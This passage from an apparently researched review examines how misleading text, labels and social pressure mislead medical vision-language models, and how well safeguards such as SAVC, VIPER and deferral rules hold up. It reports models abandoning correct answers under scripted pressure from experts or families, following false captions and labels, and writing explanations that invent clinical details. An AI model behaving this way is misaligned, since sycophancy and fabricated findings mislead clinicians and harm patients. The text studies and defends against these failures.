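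The same kind of shift hurts a model that is already well balanced. On the second dataset, InternVL3.5-14B's accuracy fell from 85.0% with patient data alone to 50.5% with the MRI phrase. By the same calculation, its false alarms rose from about 53 to about 638 among 849 people without cognitive decline. Across the 12 models, F1 rose in six and fell in six on this dataset. Whether mentioning a scan helps or harms therefore depends on the model, the disease and how readily the model gave the diagnosis before.

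### What the scans themselves added

Vu and Balloccu regard these shifts as unjustified because, they argue, the scans carry no reliable diagnostic signal for individual patients. Their evidence is good for depression, where two earlier studies of the same group of people achieved only about 56% accuracy with single brain measures and at most 62% with machine learning that combined several kinds of data. The claim is harder to accept for cognitive decline, which neither study covered. Loss of brain tissue is a recognised sign of Alzheimer's disease, so a real scan might legitimately change the answer.

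The researchers also added the real MRI pictures and written measurements of brain regions to the prompt, then replaced the pictures with a photograph of a dog or a stylised drawing of a brain. The measurements stayed, so this swap tests only the picture. On the depression data, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an F1 score of 0.845 with the real picture and 0.849 with the substitute. On the cognitive data, its scores were 0.775 and 0.778. Some models' scores changed more, and InternVL3.5-14B's score on the depression data rose from 0.587 to 0.703 with the substitute. The models gained little from what the scans showed, whether or not the scans contained useful evidence.

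It is less clear which part of the phrase matters. Vu and Balloccu tried 19 other phrases on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and only two raised the average probability of depression among patients: "Brain MRI findings are available" and "Diagnostic results are available". They conclude that announcing an available result triggers the effect. But the results are weak support for a general rule about wording, because each phrase raised the probability by only 0.02, and "Brain scans have been performed" lowered it by 0.01.

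The explanations did little to help readers recognise unfounded predictions. A clinical psychologist rated 48 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's explanations from 1 to 4 for faithfulness to the patient data. The average was about 2.1 with patient data alone and 2.8 with the MRI material included, and the model invented clinical details in both conditions. This result is preliminary because it comes from one rater and one small model, but it suggests that the MRI material made the explanations more convincing without making them trustworthy.

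Vu and Balloccu then trained the same model to prefer correct answers that did not mention MRI findings. Afterwards, the phrase hardly affected its predictions on the depression data, with an F1 score of 0.459 without it and 0.496 with it. The researchers describe this as a collapse towards chance, which they put at 0.52. That figure is too high because it averages the scores for patients and healthy people, while the model's scores are for recognising patients only. Guessing "depression" at random for 40% of the people would score about 0.40. The trained model therefore did somewhat better than chance, but far worse than the untrained model had done with the phrase, when it scored 0.728.

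## Open-weight and commercial models compared

The strongest general-purpose models are commercial, so a hospital might expect commercial models to be harder to mislead than open-weight ones. Three of the studies above tested both kinds. Restrepo and colleagues used contradictory text and old reports, Lee and colleagues rewrote draft notes, and Chiu and colleagues labelled authentic images as AI-edited. The table gives accuracy before and after each change.

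| Change to the record | General open-weight models | Medical open-weight models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a patient with the opposite label | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 78% to 20%; Qwen2-VL-7B: 81% to 20% | MedGemma-4B: 76% to 28%; MedGemma-1.5-4B: 79% to 26% | GPT-5: 83% to 18%; Gemini 3 Pro: 83% to 17% |
| Up to five old reports added | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 79% to 66%; Janus-Pro-7B: 70% to 53% | MedGemma-4B: 84% to 80%; MedGemma-1.5-4B: 85% to 71% | GPT-5: 86% to 84%; Gemini 3 Pro: 86% to 85% |
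| Draft note that names a wrong finding | Mean of five: 18.0% to 5.5% | Mean of two: 33.8% to 16.3% | Mean of three: 26.7% to 11.0% |
| "Edited by Nano Banana" label on authentic images | Qwen3-VL-32B collapsed; Qwen3-VL-8B held up much better | MedGemma-27B: 97.6% to 0.0%; MedGemma-4B: 100.0% to 7.6% (chest X-rays) | Gemini models: to nearly zero |

For the draft note, the starting figure is accuracy from the X-ray alone. In the other rows, the model already had an unaltered record.

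The commercial models had a clear advantage only with old reports, which a model can disregard by reading the text carefully. When the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, only the X-ray could show that it was wrong, and the commercial models did slightly worse than the open-weight ones. A plausible explanation is that the commercial models understand documents better but give the image no more weight than the open-weight models do, although none of these studies tested that directly.

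In the draft-note test, the scores of two models that read X-rays about equally well fell by about the same amount. The open-weight Qwen3.5-9B went from 30.0% to 9.2%, and the commercial GPT-5.5 went from 30.4% to 10.8%.

### What a larger model gains

Size did not predict which models followed the AI-editing label. Qwen3-VL-32B's performance collapsed on all three image collections, while the 8B version was far more robust. The 14B version of InternVL-3.5, however, did better than the 8B version on both chest X-ray collections and about equally well on skin images. Both sizes of MedGemma failed. Larger models did tend to fail more defensibly, because they more often changed the final answer without changing their description of the image.

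*Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of model sizes on HEART, a set of misleading cases. The models classified medical images first without misleading text, then with a false caption in the prompt, and then with a prompt that suggested a misleading label. Random guessing would be right 41.7% of the time.

| Model | Size | No misleading text | False caption | Suggested label |
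|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 7B / 72B | 51.6% / 59.4% | 2.4% / 5.8% | 10.1% / 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B / 30B | 67.6% / 66.8% | 8.6% / 13.2% | 28.2% / 28.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (medical) | 7B / 34B | 57.3% / 59.1% | 7.2% / 10.1% | 30.7% / 14.9% |
| Lingshu (medical) | 7B / 32B | 78.8% / 68.9% | 18.8% / 29.8% | 45.4% / 56.9% |
| Hulu-Med (medical) | 7B / 32B | 61.2% / 68.4% | 0.0% / 4.1% | 18.6% / 35.4% |
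| GLM-4.5V | 106B | 70.2% | 8.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (commercial) | undisclosed | 70.2% | 10.9% | 38.5% |

With a false caption, the larger version in each of the five pairs scored higher, but only by 3 to 11 points. Every model scored well below the roughly 42% expected from guessing, which means the models were following the caption and were not just confused. GLM-4.5V, the largest open-weight model tested, and GPT-5.2, the commercial model, started from the same accuracy and ended 2.3 points apart, so false captions misled them about equally. Suggested labels misled GPT-5.2 less than GLM-4.5V, and misled Lingshu-32B least of the three.

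A large model may also make little use of the image, as Mistral-Small-4-119B did in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues.

Large commercial systems seem to have more of an advantage in deciding what to do about a finding than in recognising it. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) compared medical open-weight models with general-purpose chatbots on previously unseen wound photographs. ChatGPT scored highest, at 72.5%. Most of the models could identify dead tissue or signs of infection, and their scores differed most on choosing a scan or a treatment. Skill at these choices is useful in a clinic, but it does not help a model detect that a report contradicts the image.

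### What medical training adds

Lee and colleagues point out that the medical models lost the most accuracy with the rewritten draft note, 17.5 points, and conclude that specialisation does not protect against misleading text. The medical models also started with the highest accuracy, and lost 52% of it, compared with 59% for the commercial models and 69% for the general open-weight ones.

That better result comes mainly from one of the two medical models. NV-Reason-CXR-3B, built for chest X-rays, fell from 35.8% to 20.4%, while MedGemma-1.5 fell from 31.7% to 12.1%, a relative loss close to GPT-5.5's. NV-Reason-CXR-3B also gained less from a correct draft note, reaching 58.8% with one, compared with 70.8% for GPT-5.5. It therefore seems to rely less on text of any kind, which does not mean it is better at judging whether a text is right.

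Comparing a medical model with its general counterpart is a fairer way to measure the effect of medical training. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma-3-4B with MedGemma-4B, and LLaVA-7B with LLaVA-Med-7B. The second pair is a looser match, because the general model is version 1.6 and the medical one is version 1.5. The tasks were to detect brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma on skin images and invasive breast cancer in tissue samples. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without, and the models received no patient record. The researchers asked each question in six wordings, with and without an instruction to answer in one word.

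Medical training helped one model find brain tumours and hurt the other. MedGemma's F1 score was 83%, against 70% for Gemma, while LLaVA-Med scored 25% and LLaVA 66%. On breast cancer tissue, Gemma did better than MedGemma, which scored 38%. F1 can mislead here, because a model that reported the disease in every image would score 67%. LLaVA-Med's published scores for pneumonia imply that it reported the disease in all 100 X-rays under four of the six wordings and in none under the other two.

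Even MedGemma's lead over Gemma depended on the prompt. When asked for a one-word answer, MedGemma was right 68% of the time across the four tasks and Gemma 45%. Without that instruction, MedGemma's accuracy fell to 36% because it declined to answer in 38% of cases, while Gemma's stayed at 45%. Listing "No pneumonia" before "Pneumonia" raised MedGemma's accuracy from 56% to 75%. McLaughlin and colleagues also had the models describe each image freely, then had GPT-5.1 make a diagnosis from the description alone. For pneumonia, the two models' descriptions were about equally informative: GPT-5.1's diagnoses had an F1 score of 64% using MedGemma's descriptions and 65% using Gemma's.

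Evidence from models' internal layers also reflects poorly on medical training. *MedProb* (2026) trained simple classifiers to extract clinical information from each layer of a model. In the deepest layers, the classifiers succeeded more often with the general Qwen2.5-VL than with its medically trained counterpart, MedVLThinker, at both 3 and 32 billion parameters.

The evidence above does not involve misleading text, but the tests of the Aloe-Vision models do. Guasch-Martí and colleagues made these models by training Qwen2-VL on a mixture of medical and general data. After training, accuracy with a false caption rose from 2.4% to 15.0% for the 7B model and from 5.8% to 8.2% for the 72B model. Accuracy with a wrong label suggested in the prompt rose much more, to 41.6% and 75.0%. The 72B model's 75.0% is odd because it scored only 63.0% without a suggestion. It may have learned to avoid any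 suggested label, which would help in a test where the suggestion is always wrong and do harm elsewhere. On tasks about a marked region of the image, the gains were small or absent.

In the older EchoBench test, medical models were among the most likely to follow wrong suggestions. Yuan and colleagues write that most of them did so in over 95% of cases, but their results show this for only two of the four. LLaVA-Med's rate was 98.8%, compared with 55.4% for the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. DeepSeek-VL-7B, a small general-purpose open-weight model, had the lowest rate of all 24 models at 38.5%, below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

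Training on misleading examples had a larger effect than model size or medical data. In a second training stage, Guasch-Martí and colleagues used 17,200 such examples, all based on one collection of fracture X-rays. Accuracy with a false caption rose from 15.0% to 43.8% for the 7B model and from 8.2% to 51.0% for the 72B model, while accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The test used other types of image but the same types of attack. All its captions were false, so it did not measure whether the models still benefit from true ones.

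### How fair the comparison is

Most of the open-weight models were small. Those in Restrepo and colleagues' study had 4 to 11 billion parameters, and those in Lee and colleagues' had 3 to 12 billion. Chiu and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, the most their four graphics cards could handle. Commercial providers do not disclose the size of their models, but some of the apparent difference between open-weight and commercial models may be due to size. A commercial service may also be more than a single model, which is why Guasch-Martí and colleagues treat GPT-5.2 only as a reference point.

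The models' ages complicate the comparison. Every commercial model in the three studies is older than those on sale in December 2026. LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, dates from 2023, while Restrepo and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, so LLaVA's 13-point loss when given old reports may reflect its age as much as its being open-weight. But newer models don't always do better, since MedGemma-1.5 lost 14 points in that test and the original MedGemma lost only 4.

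The open-weight and commercial models also ran under different settings. In Restrepo and colleagues' study, only GPT-5's answers could vary between runs. Lee and colleagues limited the open-weight models to 8 tokens but allowed the commercial ones 1,024, which left room for some hidden reasoning even at the minimal setting. Chiu and colleagues used each developer's defaults. It is hard to say which group these differences favour, since extra reasoning made the small ophthalmology model in Park and Park's test easier to mislead.

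These problems rule out any precise ranking, but they matter less for the main negative result. If commercial development protected models, the effect should have shown up somewhere in the contradictory-text test, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the two lowest scores of the models in the table.

### Tests of current models

Two studies from November 2026 tested much newer commercial models. Neither used misleading record text, but both are relevant to how consistently these models' answers follow what an image shows.

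*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* covers nine commercial models, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, and six open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used software to paint over a lesion, such as a polyp or a brain tumour, with plausible healthy tissue. In a control image, they painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap,

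ESG = P(finding denied | lesion erased) − P(finding denied | control edit),

where "denied" includes replies in which the model would not decide. The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1 for one that responds perfectly to the lesion.

| | Nine commercial models | Six open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on images with a lesion | 82.9% to 88.8% | 14.4% to 75.8% |
| Still reported the erased lesion | 41.1% to 61.6% | 5.5% to 54.3% |
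| Reported a finding on an unedited image without a lesion | 9.0% to 30.9% | 12.5% to 24.7% |
| Evidence sensitivity gap | 0.269 to 0.470 | 0.146 to 0.416 |

The commercial models were much better at finding lesions, but they often still reported lesions that had been erased. The two groups overlap on the evidence sensitivity gap. The open-weight Lingshu-7B scored 0.416, which would have placed it second among the commercial models, although it was correct on only 52.7% of the images with a lesion. The model with the lowest rate of reporting erased lesions, 5.5%, rarely reported a lesion at all.

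Two specialists who did not know which images were edited still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 erasures they accepted, the commercial models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%), so leftover traces cannot explain the whole effect. On a subset of 150 cases, three of the commercial models still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of erased lesions under every setting tried, including the highest level of reasoning.

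The result for blank images was better. When the researchers replaced the picture with plain grey, none of the nine commercial models reported the finding, and all asked for a better image. Older frontier models had often described images they were never given. However, the instructions in the new test explicitly gave the models the option of asking for a better image, which a hospital's prompt may not do.

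Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing misleading context in *Trick-or-Treat*, although their context is an X-ray rather than text. They generated 80 artificial photographs of patients and paired them with 40 real chest X-rays. In half of the pairs, the photograph and the X-ray pointed to the same disease. In the others, the photograph showed a similar-looking but unrelated condition, such as ordinary acne in place of chickenpox. The table gives the share of these unrelated photographs in which a model described a clinically significant abnormality that was not there.

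| Model | Photograph alone | With the mismatched X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |

The increase is statistically clear for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 but not for Gemini. In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly recognised a harmless birthmark in the photograph, but described it as bruising when also given an X-ray that suggested an injury. When the two images belonged together, all three models made fewer mistakes than with the photograph alone, so context helped and harmed them much as text did the older models. The photographs were deliberately difficult, and another AI model scored the answers. It is still reasonable to expect a wrong report to sway these models to some degree, but the experiment cannot show how much.

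The largest open-weight model tested with misleading text is GLM-4.5V, which has 106 billion parameters. That is less than half the size of Qwen3-235B, the text model that already runs in Yuksel's hospital.

### What each kind of access allows

A downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues could name the exact revision of Qwen3.5-9B they tested, so anyone can repeat their experiment on the same parameters. This isn't possible for the commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested, because none of the three providers returned an identifier for the version that answered.

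Some providers offer dated versions, and Restrepo and colleagues used one for GPT-5, but the provider decides how long each one stays available. A hospital that has tested a commercial model therefore needs a contract that fixes the version and requires enough notice to test its successor. With an open-weight model, the hospital needs no such contract, but it gets improvements only if its own staff install them.

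Access to a model's parameters lets researchers look for the cause of a failure. McLaughlin and colleagues measured how well the image encoders separated diseased from healthy images, on a scale from 0 (the groups overlap) to 1 (they are clearly apart). The average was 0.10 for brain tumours and only 0.026 for chest X-rays. If the encoder hardly separates the two groups, rewording the question can help only to a limited extent. Hospitals so far benefit mostly indirectly from this access, since attempts to turn internal signals into a warning about individual patients have failed.

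A hospital that uses an open-weight model can also retrain it, but then has to find out for itself where the retraining doesn't help. In the lesion-erasing study, retraining Qwen3.5-4B on edited images of the same kind cut the share of erased lesions it reported from 42.0% to 9.6%, well below that of any of the nine commercial models. Its accuracy on images with a lesion rose from 75.8% to 84.9%. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, the retrained model was no more sensitive to the evidence than the original. In a collection from new sources, it was correct on 47.6% of the images with a lesion, while Gemini 4 Argon was correct on 74.1%.

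Privacy is the clearest difference. Yuksel's in-house assistant complies with European data protection law without involving an outside model provider. With a commercial service, the hospital depends on contract terms that govern where the provider stores the data, how long it keeps them and whether it may train on them.

Small models need little enough computing power that a hospital can run them locally and test them thoroughly. Lee and colleagues ran their seven open-weight models on one machine with four graphics cards, and each model took between 12 minutes and about two hours to answer all 2,522 items. Models with 100 billion parameters or more need far more memory, so a hospital that must keep its data in-house and has only one four-card machine is largely limited to the smaller models. These missed many more lesions than the commercial models in the November test.

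## Technical safeguards during use

Developers and hospitals can try to limit the effect of misleading text by changing the instructions, the record, the order of the inputs or the model. Most studies of these safeguards have measured only the errors prevented, not the useful context lost.

### Instructions to trust the image

The simplest safeguard is to instruct the model in the prompt to prioritise the image over the report. Restrepo and colleagues repeated their text-swap test with this instruction, and the models behaved much as they had without it. However, the instruction was part of a role-play prompt that also changed the format, so the test did not isolate the instruction's effect.

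Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested two warnings on MedGemma-27B, asking it one question about each of 3,199 X-rays. In the first warning, they said that the report described an earlier study and told the model to answer from the current image. In the second, they said that the report was unverified, might not describe this image and might be wrong. They then replaced each X-ray and counted how many answers changed.

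| Prompt | Answers changed by the new X-ray |
|---|---|
| Report without a warning | 1.22% |
| Report described as coming from an earlier study | 1.72% |
| Report described as possibly wrong | 1.50% |
| No report | 18.26% |

The stronger warning's effect is small enough to be due to chance. In the 2,321 cases where the new X-ray had a different label for the finding, the warned model's answer matched that label only 8.5% of the time. The answers changed equally often whether the "earlier study" sentence was true, as it was for about half of the pairs, or false. But the prompt contained no dates, so the model could hardly have told the true cases from the false ones.

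Telling a model to ignore the misleading field by name does not work reliably either. Chiu and colleagues tested this on images that a model had judged correctly until they added a source field. Telling the model to ignore that field restored the correct verdict in 1.8% to 28.3% of cases for MedGemma-27B, depending on the image collection, and in 11.4% to 51.2% for Lingshu-7B.

The best result for an instruction comes from a small pilot with GPT-5.5. Lee and colleagues compared three instructions on 73 X-rays that the model had classified correctly from the image alone. The table shows the harmful flip rates.

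| Instruction | Misleading earlier report | Misleading draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| The current image is the primary evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Prefer the image if the text disagrees with it | 37.0% | 41.1% |

Telling the model that the image was the primary evidence made no clear difference. Telling it what to do when the image and text conflicted lowered the rate by 17.8 percentage points for the earlier report (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 28.8) and by 35.6 points for the draft note (24.7 to 46.6). This instruction prevented almost half of the flips caused by the note, but the model still followed the text in many cases.

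It is unclear why this instruction worked when others failed. Stating a rule for conflicts may help, or GPT-5.5 may follow such rules better than the other models. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the test with reliable documents, so GPT-5.5 may have started to ignore all text. They do not claim that the instruction improved its judgement of when to use the record.

### The price of ignoring the record

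The main MC-CXR results give a rough idea of what GPT-5.5 would lose if it ignored the text altogether. Let I be its accuracy from the image alone, R its accuracy with reliable text and M its accuracy with misleading text. If a share q of the texts is misleading, its accuracy with text is

(1 − q) × R + q × M.

The text stops being useful on average when this equals I, which happens at

q = (R − I) / (R − M).

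GPT-5.5's accuracy from the image alone was 30.4%.

| Text | Accuracy, reliable version | Accuracy, misleading version | Share that must be misleading before ignoring the text pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft note | 70.8% | 10.8% | 67% |
| Earlier report | 41.2% | 15.4% | 42% |
| Reason for the scan | 37.1% | 27.9% | 73% |

Two thirds of the draft notes would have to name a wrong finding before GPT-5.5 did better without them. This calculation overstates the benefit of the notes, because the reliable ones state the correct finding by design. It also treats all errors as equally serious. For a model that read X-rays well, the threshold would be much lower. But for a model as weak at reading images as GPT-5.5, a safeguard that discards all text would usually do more harm than it prevents.

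### Replacing a suspicious field

Chiu and colleagues propose a more selective method, Shortcut-Aware Visual Commitment (SAVC). A shortcut here is a metadata field that someone could use to tell whether an image is real or fake without looking at it. SAVC works without retraining or a list of suspect fields prepared in advance.

In this example, an authentic chest X-ray has a source field that reads "Edited by Nano Banana". The verdicts below are invented, but the steps follow the method.

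1. GPT-5-mini, a separate language model, receives only the metadata and flags fields that could decide the question by themselves. It flags the source field.
2. MedGemma-27B judges the X-ray with the original metadata and answers "fake". It then judges the X-ray with the source changed to "Unknown" and answers "real". Because the verdict changed, the software treats the field as a confirmed shortcut.
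3. MedGemma judges the X-ray without any metadata. It answers "real" and rates its confidence as medium.
4. The software applies fixed rules to choose between the verdicts. Here it takes the one given with the source set to "Unknown", so the final answer is "real".

This takes four model calls, one to GPT-5-mini and three to MedGemma, where an ordinary answer takes one. If GPT-5-mini flags nothing, the software skips the second step and needs only two calls. The rules are:

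| Did replacing the field change the verdict? | Confidence from the image alone | Final verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No, or no field flagged | Any | The image alone |
| Yes | High | The image alone |
| Yes | Medium or low | The image and the metadata with "Unknown" |

Under these rules, the software oddly discards all the metadata if they seem harmless, and the remaining metadata can influence the answer only if it has found a shortcut among them. Discarding them may do little harm when the question is whether an image is authentic. InternVL-3.5-8B recognised 32.4% of the AI-edited skin images without metadata and only 10.0% with the basic metadata. For a diagnosis, however, the same rules would usually discard the patient's age, symptoms and earlier reports.

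The rules also rely on the model's rating of its own confidence. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain MRI, cites a comparison of nine ways to estimate a VLM's confidence. The methods differed most for high-confidence answers, which a clinician would be most likely to act on.

### How SAVC performed

The table shows how often each method gave the correct verdict on images the model had misjudged because of the source field. MedGemma-27B's images had the explicit AI-editing label, and Lingshu-7B's had the label "AI-preprocessed".

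| Model and images | Cases | Told to ignore the field | Image alone | SAVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, chest X-rays | 488 | 17.2% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| MedGemma-27B, skin images | 500 | 1.8% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| MedGemma-27B, children's chest X-rays | 198 | 28.3% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, chest X-rays | 44 | 11.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Lingshu-7B, skin images | 93 | 15.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
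| Lingshu-7B, children's chest X-rays | 86 | 51.2% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

For Lingshu-7B, the whole procedure did no better than withholding the metadata. Replacing the field changed the model's verdict in fewer than one case in five, and in all of those cases it reported high confidence from the image, so every final verdict came from the image alone.

MedGemma's near-perfect scores reflect the choice of test cases. Chiu and colleagues included only images that the model had judged correctly with the basic metadata and incorrectly with the source field. There were only two possible verdicts, so if the model repeated its original mistake and replacing the field then changed its verdict, the new verdict had to be correct.

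This also explains why SAVC did better than the image alone. On chest X-rays, the software used the verdict given with "Unknown" in 12.5% of cases. The entire 7.4-point gain comes from these cases, where that verdict could not be wrong.

MedGemma had accepted 488 of the 500 authentic chest X-rays (97.6%) with the basic metadata and none with the AI-editing label. All 488 test cases are therefore authentic, and even a program that always answered "real" would have scored 100%.

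Removing the field worked better than asking the model to ignore it, but the results do not show how accurate SAVC would be on a normal mix of authentic and edited images, including those the model had judged correctly from the start.

### If the removed field was correct

Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that SAVC removes a confirmed shortcut even when the shortcut is true. A method that reliably neutralised the explicit label would lose most of the roughly 60-point rise in recognised fakes that the label produced.

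Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who can write the label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are edited, and a model always follows the label when there is one. Without a label, it recognises 20% of the edited images and accepts all the authentic ones.

If a secure system labels 90% of edited images and mislabels 0.5% of authentic ones, the label appears on 45 edited and about 5 authentic images. Without the label, the model would still recognise 9 of the 45 as edited. Removing the label would therefore let 36 more edited images through while clearing about 5 authentic ones.

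If anyone can add or delete the label, it might appear on only 2% of edited images (1 image) and 1% of authentic images (about 10). Removing the label would then clear those 10 or so authentic images of suspicion, while at most one more fake would be missed.

SAVC treats both situations alike because its test shows only that the field affects the verdict. A hospital would first have to check where the field came from, then apply SAVC only to fields that fail that check.

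### Filtering out social pressure

Appeals to authority or emotion in a prompt can also mislead models. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, tested 16 models on 4,995 questions about pathology slides and scans. After a model answered correctly, a scripted message applied one of seven kinds of pressure, such as a senior expert's rebuke, a claimed consensus or an anxious family. The models abandoned an average of 55.2% of their correct answers. The rate was 43.6% for commercial models, 53.3% for general open-weight models and 70.5% for medical ones.

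Their remedy, VIPER, is a single prompt with two stages. The model first acts as a filter, summarizing the image features, measurements and medical facts and leaving out criticism, emotional appeals and other people's opinions. It then acts as a medical expert and must cite visual findings before choosing an answer. The original message stays in the input, but the researchers expect the model to give more attention to the text it just wrote.

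They measured a resistance rate, the share of answers lost to pressure that a model gets right with the remedy. The averages across the models were:

| Remedy | Average resistance rate |
|---|---|
| VIPER | 40.6% |
| Acting as a confident expert | 35.8% |
| Instruction to focus on the image | 24.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% |

VIPER's lead over simply having the model act as an expert is uncertain, because when Xu and colleagues break down VIPER's results by kind of pressure, they average only 33.3%. The largest discrepancy is for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose resistance rate is 94.7% in the overall results but 18.8% in the breakdown. Readers should treat the 94.7% with caution, although it is the paper's headline result.

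VIPER worked best against warnings about ethical and economic consequences (55.0%) and much less well against an expert's correction (20.3%) or a suggestion to reconsider one particular wrong option (17.7%). The last two are the most similar to errors in a medical record, which typically name a specific finding and come from a professional.

Xu and colleagues attribute VIPER's benefit to reduced attention to the social text. Pressure raised average attention to that text from 0.045 to 0.076, and VIPER lowered it to 0.052. But the instruction to focus on the image lowered it almost as far, to 0.053, and was much less effective, so reduced attention cannot be the whole explanation.

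The resistance rate covers only answers that pressure had changed, so it omits any correct answers that the filter might make wrong. The researchers state that VIPER does not reduce ordinary accuracy, but they publish no figures for this. Some of the questions are poor tests of image reading. One question, about how many infarcts an image shows, has the options "hematologic", "2", "four" and "yes", so a model could rule out half of them without the image.

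This kind of filter removes valid corrections. In the test, every objection was wrong because the model had already answered correctly, but in a hospital a senior radiologist who objects will often be right. The filter may also let false clinical statements through. A draft note that wrongly reports "moderate left consolidation" may contain no pressuring language for the filter to remove, and the model may copy the finding into the summary as fact.

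### Describing the image first

Software can also make the model describe the image before it answers. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested this on 200 skin images with the main lesion masked. When MedGemma-4B answered directly, it still made a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When it had to describe the visible features first, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases.

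The preceding test contained no misleading record. Park and Park's retinal test included a false sentence in the prompt, and describing the lesions step by step made the model less accurate, perhaps because the false sentence also shaped the description. If so, the software should withhold the record until the model has described the image, as SAVC does when it asks for a verdict without metadata.

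A model that receives the patient's history only after describing the image cannot use that history to guide its search. In the experiment with children's X-rays that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, readers who received the history only after viewing the image lost about three quarters of its benefit. One compromise, which none of these studies tested, would be to tell the model at the start where the patient has pain but hold back suspected diagnoses and earlier reports until it has described the image.

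Software could then compare the model's answers before and after it receives the record, and send any disagreement to a person. The MC-CXR averages suggest that this would produce many alerts. When given the patient's real earlier report, the ten models changed from right to wrong in about 7 of every 100 cases and from wrong to right in about 16. The software would therefore flag at least 23 of every 100 cases even with a genuine report, and most of those changes would be improvements.

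### Letting the model decline to answer

If the image and the record conflict, the safest reply may be that the model cannot decide. *Answer or Defer?* traces the formal treatment of this choice to Chow's reject option, which weighs the cost of errors against the cost of not answering. In its simplest form, a model should answer only if

(1 − p) × cost of an error < cost of a human review,

where p is the probability that its answer is correct. If an error is as costly as 20 reviews, p must be above 95%.

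The rule works only if the model estimates p well, and misleading text can distort that estimate. In the 2025 study by Restrepo and co-authors, contradictory reports made some models more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. *Answer or Defer?* points out that researchers usually fit deferral methods on data similar to what the model will receive in use. A hospital that sets its threshold using correctly filed records can't assume the threshold will work on misfiled ones.

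Models do abstain when evidence is visibly missing. Khoramfar and colleagues removed the MRI slices that showed a brain tumour and added explicit guidance on when to answer "unsure". With the guidance, GPT-5.4 answered "unsure" for 80.0% of patients on contrast scans, up from 73.3%, and for 97.8% on T2 scans, up from 90.0%. These gains amount to six and seven patients out of 90. The guidance hardly changed the model's answers on complete scans, so it appears to have done little harm.

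Contradictory evidence is harder to handle. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues allowed MedGemma-27B to answer "Uncertain", but this gave no warning of a mismatch between the report and the X-ray. The model chose "Uncertain" in 1.5% of cases with a report, whether or not the X-ray matched. Without a report it never did, although it read the replacement X-rays no better than chance in that test.

Asking models directly about a conflict has also failed, at least with older models. The four that Eldagla and colleagues tested never reported a contradiction between an X-ray and a mismatched report. The researchers recommend turning the models' weak internal signal into a graded statement of uncertainty, but with an AUROC of about 0.65, it would make a poor alarm. If the signal's values for matched and mismatched pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that falsely flags 10% of matched pairs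 would catch about 23% of mismatches. In 1,000 cases with 20 mismatched reports, it would catch about 5 of them and raise 98 false alarms.

A model that declines to answer whenever its own reading of the image disagrees with the report would often withhold the right answer, because the report is usually more reliable than the model.

### Selecting what to retrieve

When software adds documents automatically, it can filter them before the model receives them. *Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations* (2026) describes two systems that do this, RULE and MMed-RAG. RULE chooses how many documents to include, using a method designed to limit the risk of factual errors. MMed-RAG uses search tools suited to each medical field and adapts its selection of documents to the case. Both also train the model to rely less on the retrieved documents.

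Limiting the number of documents gives the model less text to copy, but the remaining text may still not fit the patient. The filter that worked best for Idoko and colleagues required knowing the patient's findings in advance. A hospital could use a separate image classifier to estimate those findings, though the classifier's mistakes would affect which reports the model receives.

Many systems search for reports mainly with the image and leave out the question, so they can retrieve reports on similar-looking X-rays without finding any that help answer it. Searching with both the image and the question might retrieve more relevant text. Any strict filter may still remove an unusual but important document, such as an old report that describes a rare condition and resembles nothing in the current scan.

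### Changing how the model weighs image and text

Contrastive decoding changes the choice of words without retraining the model. The software runs the model with and without the image and amplifies the difference. In a simple version, the adjusted score for each possible next token is

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with image and text − α × score with text only,

where α sets the strength. If the contributions of text and image simply add up to T + V, the adjusted score is T + (1 + α) × V, so the method amounts to a heavier weight on the image. Suppose the log-odds in favour of an effusion are 3 from the text and −2 from the image. The total is 1, and the model reports an effusion. With α = 1, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and it does not.

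This helps only if the model has read the image correctly. If the effusion is real but the model has missed it in the image, the method turns a correct answer into a wrong one. It also requires access to token scores, which not every API provides.

With an open-weight model, researchers can suppress the parts of the network that pass on misleading text. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry out the attention operation in parallel. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, measured how strongly a model prefers the wrong answer,

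δ = log P(wrong answer) − log P(right answer),

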